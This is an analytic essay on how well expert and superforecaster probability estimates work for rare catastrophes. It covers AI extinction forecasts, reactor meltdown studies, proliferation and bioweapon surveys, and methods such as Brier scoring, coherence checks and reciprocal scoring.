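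The sceptics thought it extremely hard to kill everyone, since some people live in remote places and an AI might have no reason to pursue them. When asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity instead, their median forecast rose to 1%. The concerned group's was 32%, so the difficulty of reaching the last survivors explains little of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, participants with low forecasts for biological attacks argued that pathogens are less attractive than bullets or bombs because they are costly to develop and impossible to aim. Others expected technology to let more people make them.

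In the 2026 panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. A smaller disaster would therefore be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also lead to a stronger response, and forecasters can weigh these two effects differently. In the 2023 study, the concerned group estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, there had been two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median was 37% in the ten-minute version of the question and 17% in the one-hour version. If the events didn't happen, it was 23% in both. The wording may have differed, but perhaps people with an hour to think gave more weight to how governments would react.

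**Starting assumptions about rare events.** The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many less intelligent species. Both groups also multiplied probabilities, but of different things. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 94% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, and neither set of five numbers looks unreasonable by itself.

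A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the concerned group listed the argument about survival first, but the sceptics left it out of their summary of the concerned group's views. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than how the concerned group combined them.

Historical frequencies don't remove this kind of disagreement. In the tournament, teams most often estimated that pandemics of natural origin killing over 1% of humanity had occurred at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. But the superforecasters' median was 3.63%, because most participants thought modern medicine had greatly reduced the danger. For biological weapons, participants couldn't agree whether to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. The answer format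 can matter even more. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a risk of extinction about a million times lower when answering in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to this, but the institute hadn't tested them.

The disagreement may partly reflect who chose to participate. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who joined and stayed may also have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. But skilled forecasters aren't always sceptical about AI. Samotsvety Forecasting, a group whose members have strong records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier AI catastrophe prevented it. The group admits that it leans towards effective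 altruism because it recruited some members through social connections. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but the gap between this estimate and the superforecasters' 2% seems too large for definitions alone to explain.

Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain that, so a general view of how fragile the world is probably affects all three estimates.

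### When discussion narrows the range

Argument alone hardly changed anyone's forecasts in 2022 or 2023. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong in their lifetime. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

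But two people who weigh evidence perfectly can also stay far apart. Under Bayes' theorem, a person's new odds are their old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) and a concerned person at 25% (odds of 1 to 3) see evidence that both consider ten times as probable if the catastrophe is coming. The sceptic should move to 1% and the concerned person to 77%, which widens the gap between them from 25 points to 76. Evidence brings people together when it surprises one side much more than the other, as a positive finding by METR would surprise the sceptics, or when there is so much of it that the starting points no longer matter.

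The laboratory trial with novices gave forecasters plentiful evidence, and their forecasts for a repeat of the trial converged, since the first trial had measured almost exactly what they had to predict. Their forecasts of an epidemic, which depend on many other factors, changed far less.

A year of progress in AI had a similar but weaker effect on the LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel answered the same question twice about how important a technology AI would become. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had most often chosen "technology of the decade", but 43% now chose the century. Both groups moved in the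 same direction, which had not happened during four months of argument in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those results don't show which group should defer to the other. Discussion has been more useful for finding out what to measure next. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without such demonstrations. An organiser with money for only one more exercise would probably learn more by paying for tests of these abilities, and asking both groups to forecast the results beforehand, than by arranging another two months of calls.

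## How did expert judgement fare on earlier dangers with little or no record?

Panels on AI are too recent for anyone to have scored their long-range forecasts. Experts began estimating other dangers with little or no record much earlier, so some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened. Nuclear engineers estimated how often reactors would melt down when they had almost no accidents to count, and reactors have since run for decades. Security specialists estimated the probability of attacks with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over a ten-year period that has now ended.

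### Reactor meltdowns

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told the US Congress that the worst accident at a nuclear reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, polled experts on how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, their answer was about one in a million per reactor per year, and the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. The poll didn't show how the experts reached their number, so nobody could later tell which part of the problem they had misjudged.

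The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) took the opposite approach. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the three-year, $3 million project. Their team used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure, such as emergency cooling that does not start, and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the team used expert judgement where counts were missing. By multiplying and adding probabilities along the branches, the team estimated a meltdown rate of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

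The arithmetic is only as accurate as its assumptions about how often failures occur together. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire, both fail about one time in 1,000. An analyst who knows exactly how often each pump fails can therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often both fail. In March 1975, seven months before the final study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that served several safety systems.

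After vigorous criticism of the study's calculations, the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, set up a seven-member review committee in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the fault-tree method. According to the NRC's summary, the reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed that its error bounds were, in general, greatly understated. They also complained that the study was hard for outsiders to follow and that its staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) agrees that the study's executive summary presented very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified.

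The anti-nuclear group WISE quotes a January 1979 statement in which the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident made the estimate of one in 20,000 look badly wrong, but it also showed the value of the method. A stuck valve and operator errors caused the accident, and the fault trees had ranked small leaks and human error as larger dangers than the burst main pipe that had preoccupied regulators.

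The table compares the estimate with the operating record. The years of operation are rounded, and the last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as occurred if the true rate was one in 20,000.

| Reactors | Reactor-years | Meltdown accidents expected | Accidents that happened | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, to March 1979 | 430 | 0.02 | 1 | 2% |
| United States, to 2026 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
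| World, to 2026 | 20,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima counts once, although three reactors melted there, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The study analysed only two American plants, and Chernobyl was a very different kind of reactor, so comparing the estimate with the worldwide record favours the study's critics. The figures suggest that the estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three or four, which is a respectable result for an accident that engineers had barely seen.

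The study's defenders did worse. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which covered reviews commissioned by the electricity industry, concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Dividing the study's meltdown rate by 12 gives one in 240,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the accident at Three Mile Island would have had only a 2% chance of happening in all the years that American reactors have run. Even after the accident, *WASH-1400*, a 1981 article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, argued from operating experience that the meltdown probability could not be an underestimate. However, the industry's reviewers agreed with Lewis that the study's ranges were too narrow, and put the error at a factor of 13.

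### What the larger elicitation changed

The NRC published the final version of NUREG-1150, its later study of five plants, in December 1990. It addressed the earlier complaints mostly through procedure. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, explain that earlier criticism had shown the need for principles for collecting expert opinion. The organisers chose experts for diversity of opinion, trained them to avoid common biases, and documented the results in full. They published the expert panel's judgements separately from those of the project's own staff. The NRC then appointed a special committee to review the work, headed by Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis committee.

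The 1975 study had already analysed two of the five plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. For accidents that begin with a failure inside the plant, the new mean estimates were about one in 25,000 a year at Surry and one in 220,000 at Peach Bottom. The analysts estimated the risk from fires and earthquakes only for these two plants. At Peach Bottom, fires alone added roughly four times as much risk as all the internal failures, so a careful elicitation of every internal failure would have missed most of the danger there. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had the same basic type of containment as Peach Bottom, and that accident started with an earthquake and a tsunami.

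American reactors have since run for roughly 3,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. The chance of such a run is 87% if the true rate is one meltdown per 25,000 reactor-years, and still 25% if the rate is ten times higher. This record is compatible with both NUREG-1150 and a much worse estimate, so it is weak evidence that NUREG-1150 was accurate.

Near misses give more evidence about the rate of meltdowns than a single meltdown does, because they test many branches of a fault tree. Engineers call an event a precursor if it completes some of the steps towards a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports 52 significant precursors in the United States between 1969 and 1979, of which Three Mile Island was the most serious and the Browns Ferry fire the next. The main advantage of splitting a system into parts is that the parts can be tested in this way,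 but only if somebody observes them. A cyber risk model can have this advantage for steps such as breaking in through stolen passwords, which happens daily. Most steps in a biological attack have almost no record, so multiplying guesses about ten of them is no more reliable than making one guess about the whole attack.

### Senator Lugar's survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005) wrote in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". It was not a structured elicitation either, because respondents answered once, without seeing evidence or one another's reasons. But it asked for probabilities with a deadline that passed in 2015, so the answers can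 be compared with what happened.

| Attack somewhere in the world within ten years | Mean | Median | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% | None |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 32.6% | 20% | None |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 30.5% | 15% | None, on a strict reading |
| A radiological ("dirty") bomb that affects a major part of a city | 39.8% | 40% | None |

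The outcome of the chemical question depends heavily on one word. In August 2013, sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, so the attack doesn't count as terrorism, but the respondents would hardly have said the decade was free of major chemical attacks.

None of this refutes the survey. Lugar pointed out that the four risks are not independent, and he put the combined chance of some attack over ten years at up to 70%. If it was 70%, a decade without an attack had a 30% chance. A sceptic who put the combined risk at 10% would have given that decade a 90% chance. The outcome was three times as probable on the sceptic's view, so it should noticeably shift an undecided reader's opinion but not settle it.

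The specialists' forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons are easier to judge. The median respondent expected two new nuclear states in five years, four in ten years and six in twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other country has acquired nuclear weapons since. If a respondent counted North Korea as already armed in early 2005, the number of new states is zero. Only eight of the 77 people who answered for ten years expected fewer than two new states, as did only three of the 63 who answered for twenty. Lugar had called the five-year and ten-year answers "extremely consistent". The group was about right for five years, but its error grew with the horizon because respondents expected countries to keep acquiring nuclear weapons and almost none did.

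Some of the probabilities look like expressions of ignorance. More than 30% of respondents put the risk of a dirty bomb between 50% and 60%, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) tested for an excess of answers in this band and found one. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. A few such answers can raise the mean of a group that otherwise thinks an event unlikely, which may partly explain why the means for nuclear and biological attacks are so far above the medians. The median for a chemical attack is 15% over both five years and ten, which would mean that the second five years carried no risk. Slightly different sets of people answered the two questions, but a facilitator who read the answers back would probably have caught the inconsistency.

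The choice of respondents may also have mattered. Lugar invited experts whose opinions he valued, from both the left and the right. Sixty-six of 84 thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much, so the group probably included few people who considered the danger overrated.

The survey's numbers stayed in use after its ten-year forecasts ran out. The laboratory counted documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023, eight years later. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress made a similar prediction, judging a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction "more likely than not" by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* remarks that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this. No terrorist attack in those five years caused mass casualties with such a weapon. Anyone could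 have checked the prediction in January 2014, which is an advantage of forecasts with short deadlines.

### A Delphi study of biological attacks

Ten years after Lugar, Crystal Boddie and three colleagues ran a more careful exercise for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published in *Science* as *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015). They asked 59 American experts, in fields ranging from biology and public health to counterterrorism, about biological weapons, using a modified Delphi with two anonymous rounds.

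The main question put to participants was how likely it was that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%, according to Climateer Investing's *Risk* (2015), which reposts an Ars Technica report. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers tended to give higher ones than younger people.

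After the panel exchanged answers, its estimates still covered the whole scale. Boddie (2015) presented the study to diplomats in Geneva in *Assessing the Biological Threat* and described the remaining disagreement among American experts as large. Dalkey's students had moved strongly towards the median when they saw it, but they were estimating things they had no stake in, such as the number of telephones in Africa. The biological experts worked on the threats they were judging and probably arrived with settled views. They also exchanged answers without any conversation, so two people who understood "affecting" 100 people differently had little opportunity to notice the difference.

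The historical starting point depends heavily on which attacks count. In 1984, members of a religious sect in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, but thousands more had to take antibiotics. Counting only the Oregon case in the 50 years before the study gives a chance of about 18% for the next decade. Counting the anthrax letters as well gives about 33%. The panel's mean corresponds to about one attack every 12 years, a higher rate than either count gives. The experts may have had good reasons to go higher, since biological techniques had become cheaper and more widespread.

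The ten years ended in 2025, and no attack of this size has come to light. Covid-19 appeared during that time and its origin is still disputed, but US intelligence agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. Anyone who answered 100% was therefore wrong. The panel's mean earns a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, although one question is little evidence of anyone's skill. The experts agreed much more on other questions. They judged use by a state significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other groups, and 51 of the 59 thought that research on biological threats has a "red line" that it should not cross. Few of them defined the line, so they may have agreed partly on the phrase rather than on what research it rules out.

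### An adversary who adapts

In January 2006, DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which a presidential directive required to guide spending on biodefence. The assessment used an approach from nuclear safety. It followed an attack through a series of branches, from the terrorists' choice of pathogen to the number of victims, and assigned probabilities to each. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices.

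DHS asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to review the work. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) listed mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, needlessly complicated probability models, and models much more detailed than the data could support. Its most basic objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as random events with fixed probabilities, like valve failures.

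A valve's chance of sticking doesn't depend on how well the engineers have protected the pump next to it. A terrorist who learns that a country has stockpiled a vaccine can pick a different pathogen. Suppose that attackers would use pathogen A in 80% of attacks and pathogen B in 20%, and that an attack kills 1,000 people with A and 800 with B. The expected toll is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 800 = 960 deaths per attack.

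A government can afford either a vaccine against A, which cuts its toll to 100, or better hospital surveillance, which cuts both tolls by 30%. With fixed probabilities, the vaccine reduces the expected toll to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 800 = 240, while surveillance reduces it only to 672. But if every attacker who would have used A switches to B, the toll with the vaccine is 800, and surveillance is the better purchase.

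In between, the answer depends on the share s of those attackers who switch:

toll with the vaccine = 240 + 560s

The vaccine remains the better choice unless s exceeds about 77%. Real attackers may well switch less than that, because they may not know about the vaccine or may have the skills and materials for only one pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo persisted with anthrax that apparently harmed nobody. Assuming that terrorists always find the weakest point in the defences can therefore mislead as much as assuming that they never react, and anyone modelling an attacker's best response needs separate evidence about what attackers know and want.

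Adding detail to the wrong part of the model made the problem worse. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) objects that DHS's contractors varied wind speed, temperature and humidity across millions of simulated releases, yet presumed a high-quality weapon and never discussed who could make one or spread it over a city. Meteorologists have data on wind, so the contractors could model it in detail, but there were no data on the number of capable attackers, which determined the result. Righetti's model of AI and bioterrorism at least starts from that number, however uncertain it is.

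DHS replied to the critique in a technical review and promised to use all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its later biennial assessments. Years later GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that one of DHS's main laboratories still relied mainly on the assessment to set its research agenda on biological threats. The knowledge gaps that the laboratory considered most critical included missing data on pathogens that strongly affected the assessment's estimates of consequences. Using an assessment's gaps to guide research is sensible if the assessment's structure is sound, but it will not lead anyone to study a choice that the model treats as fixed.

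Experts can still give useful probabilities about people who adapt if the questions specify the defence. For example, an organiser can ask how likely terrorists are to use pathogen A if a vaccine exists and they know about it. The 2025 biosecurity panel gave a single figure, 0.4%, for the risk of an epidemic with safeguards on AI models and on orders for genetic material. If it had also estimated what share of attackers would switch to open-weight models or to suppliers that don't screen orders, readers could have worked out how much of the safeguards' benefit would remain if that share were higher.

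## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be checked?

The biosecurity panel estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and by early 2029 people will probably know whether one began. But the outcome will be very weak evidence about the forecasts. Suppose one expert gave 0.3%, the panel's median, and another gave 1.5%, its median if LLMs match the best virologists. If no epidemic occurs, the 0.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.000009 and the 1.5% forecast has 0.000225. Both are close to a perfect score of 0, and the difference between them is far smaller than the gap between good and poor forecasters on ordinary questions.

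### What the event itself can show

The table adds a third forecaster, who says such an epidemic will never happen. The last column gives the average score each forecast would earn over many years if the true risk were 0.3% a year.

| Forecast | Score if no epidemic | Score if an epidemic | Average score if the true risk is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.003000 |
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994009 | 0.002991 |
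| 1.5% | 0.000225 | 0.970225 | 0.003135 |

The 0.3% forecast has the best average score in the long run, but it beats "never" by only nine millionths of a point a year, and "never" scores better in every year without an epidemic. Someone who collected scores for a few decades would probably conclude that "never" was the most accurate forecast.

Bayes' theorem gives a more direct comparison. A year without an epidemic is 0.997/0.985, or 1.012, times as probable if the risk is 0.3% as if it is 1.5%. After n such years, the evidence favours the lower rate by

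(0.997/0.985)ⁿ to 1

The odds in favour of the lower rate reach 20 to 1 after about 247 years without an epidemic. Even if the lower rate were right, there would be a 52% chance of at least one epidemic in that time. A single epidemic would shift the odds fivefold towards the 1.5% rate, and it would take another 133 years without one to cancel that. Nobody would expect the risk to stay constant for so long, since AI, medicine and laboratories will all change.

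Forecasts of rare events need indirect checks. Researchers can test how accurate the same people are on other questions, whether their answers are consistent with one another, whether rewording a question changes the answers, and whether skilled forecasters can predict one another's answers.

### A record on nearer questions

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 persuasion tournament partly to find out whether short-term accuracy goes with particular views of long-term risk. By mid-2025, 38 of 172 questions had answers. (The total is larger than the 59 questions mentioned earlier, presumably because many asked about several dates.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

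| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. That is stronger evidence than three centuries without an epidemic could provide for choosing between 0.3% and 1.5%. But the same rapid progress in LLMs was behind all four results, so a fairer ratio is probably closer to that of a single result, between two and four to one.

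The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

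Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did much worse, about as well as a participant at the third percentile. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change scores well on such questions for the same reason that predicting "never" does in the table of epidemic forecasts, but it would be a poor guide to preparing for a disaster.

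The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't justify siding with the superforecasters on extinction by arguing that accurate forecasters tend to be less worried.

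Skill may still be relevant to long-term forecasts despite this result. Thirty-eight questions, some of them closely related, measure a person's skill only roughly, and measurement error makes correlations look weaker. If a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would show up as 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with fewer than 170 participants. A strong correlation would probably still have been visible.

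More questions resolve in 2030, and some could quickly show a difference in accuracy between the groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one.

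Later forecasts of AI have been more accurate, at least over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which SaferAI used in its cyber studies. Judging by their explanations, some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test. A cyber panel that made the same mistakes would have underestimated attackers' abilities, even if its reasoning about criminals was excellent.

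Cooke's seed questions offer a similar check within the experts' own field, and nobody has to wait for the answers. But 10 or 20 seed questions can only test whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges about one time in ten. To test her 0.3% probabilities, the analyst would need questions about more than 300 events she considers that unlikely to expect even one to happen.

Seed questions are also useful for training experts. The foundation Coefficient Giving reports in a research review that people who get feedback on their probability judgements become substantially better calibrated. The experiment it describes used general-knowledge questions. Such training may stop an expert from saying 99% when she should say 80%, but it is unclear whether it also teaches her to tell 0.3% from 0.03%, because hardly any feedback is available at that level.

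### Do the answers fit together?

Coherence can be checked immediately, without waiting for any outcome. A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it, and for any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes such a test. Researchers asked 68 computer science students about nine pairs of weather events, such as rain and wind. For each pair, the students estimated how likely each event was on a random day in Ireland, how likely both were, how likely at least one was, and how likely each was without the other. The researchers could then check the answers against the equation without any weather records.

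Suppose an expert gives a 0.2% chance to an epidemic that starts with a deliberate release, 0.2% to one that starts with an accident, practically zero to both happening in the same year, and 0.3% to at least one happening. Her first three answers imply that the last should be about 0.4%, so at least one of the four must change. An organiser can point this out but can't tell her which one. This check would have revealed several inconsistencies in earlier panels, including Lugar's respondents giving the same median chance of a chemical attack over five years as over ten.

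A single inconsistency doesn't prove that somebody reasons badly. *Surprisingly Rational* explains biases like these as sound reasoning plus random noise. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 50% and the chance of rain with wind is 45% may give answers that vary by about five points each time, and will sometimes rate rain with wind as more likely than rain. Organisers should therefore look for errors that persist when they repeat the questions or average over many pairs.

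A coherence check can reveal errors, but it can't show that probabilities are accurate. Someone who overestimates or underestimates the probability of every route to an epidemic by a factor of ten can still have coherent probabilities.

### The same question in different words

An expert with a settled belief should give equivalent answers to equivalent questions. The largest known failure of this test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, which ran alongside the tournament. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, while others who answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million.

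The odds version also included examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president, so either the format or the examples could have lowered the answers. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement proposed testing the two separately, by showing one group the lightning and presidency examples as percentages and another group odds with more common events, such as a die landing on five. They also suggested that the format might matter by itself because people usually see percentages for chances between 5% and 95%, and odds when they read about lotteries, so 0.1% feels tiny while "1 in 1,000" feels worryingly large.

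It is hard to say which median is closer to what the public believes. Most respondents had probably never thought about a number for extinction and made one up on the scale the questionnaire gave them. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views already, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates a great deal. A thousandth of the public's factor of 750,000 is 750, which is still far larger than the fivefold rise in the biosecurity panel's forecast. Any organiser can measure the effect on a particular panel by randomly assigning half the experts to each format.

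Weather researchers have found smaller framing effects. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to post a warning for winds above 20 knots. People given the probability that the wind would be above 20 knots made few errors, while those given the equivalent probability that it would be below 20 knots made far more. Two panels may therefore give inconsistent estimates if one is asked for the chance that a safeguard works and the other for the chance that it fails.

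Advice on formats for small probabilities is mixed. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests expected frequencies, such as "30 in every 10,000", for probabilities below 1%. It warns against comparing risks with different denominators, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. But in one of the weather studies, by Joslyn and Nichols, people understood a probability better than a frequency. It is probably safest to ask for the number in one format, show the expert its equivalent in the other, and let her correct it. If she is comfortable with 0.3% but startled by "30 in every 10,000 years", she has not yet settled on an estimate.

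Like coherence, this check can only fail people. An answer that survives every rewording is stable, and a stable belief can be wrong.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts comes only slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One response was to award tournament prizes for predicting other participants' forecasts. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn more the closer their predictions come to the answers of other skilled forecasters.

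The method rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will conclude. If careful work brings everybody closer to the truth, the best way to make that prediction is to do the work oneself. Researchers have tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. For that to carry over to AI extinction, effort must bring people closer to the truth there too, and there must be no easier way to guess the group's answer, because agreement is evidence of truth only if people reach it through evidence. Now that the tournament has published its medians, a participant in a repeat could answer 0.38% for AI extinction if she expected to be matched with superforecasters, and earn a good score without thinking about AI at all.

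The method works better on a question about an epidemic, where people can study trials, laboratory accidents and benchmark scores. Organisers can also reduce copying by asking new questions, so that nobody has seen an earlier median.

### The case that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views in September 2026, and that the public learned how routinely AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such estimates.

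They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. They do not claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless.

The usual way to check a probability is to count similar past events, a group statisticians call a reference class. Insurers do this with drivers, and the choice of past data might change their estimates by 20%. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, though Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro could count as one of many failed negotiations or abandoned treaties. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can show how likely superintelligent AI is to be built or to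 escape control.

Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much energy an impact would need to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

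Without counts or a theory, a probability rests on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The written reasons for these forecasts included few quantitative models and much speculation of the kind anyone could offer. A doctor's unexplained judgement may still deserve trust if she has usually been right. But a good record of predicting elections does not make someone's forecast that aliens will land this year credible, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction is just as far from the questions on which forecasters have built their records.

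They add that a good record can hide large errors on rare events. Suppose that Hal always states the true probability of an event, and Ines does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even then her expected score is only slightly worse. They calculate that to be 95% sure Hal would outscore her, one would need about a trillion forecasts from each with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

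These figures are so large mainly because Hal and Ines answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. If they answered the same questions, they would agree on 99 in 100, and luck on those would affect both scores equally. About 80,000 questions would then be enough for the Brier score, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. About four of those 800 events would happen, while Ines's forecasts imply eight. Larger errors show up after fewer questions. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, at least one event should happen 95% of the time. A person who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events would therefore look badly wrong after 300 questions.

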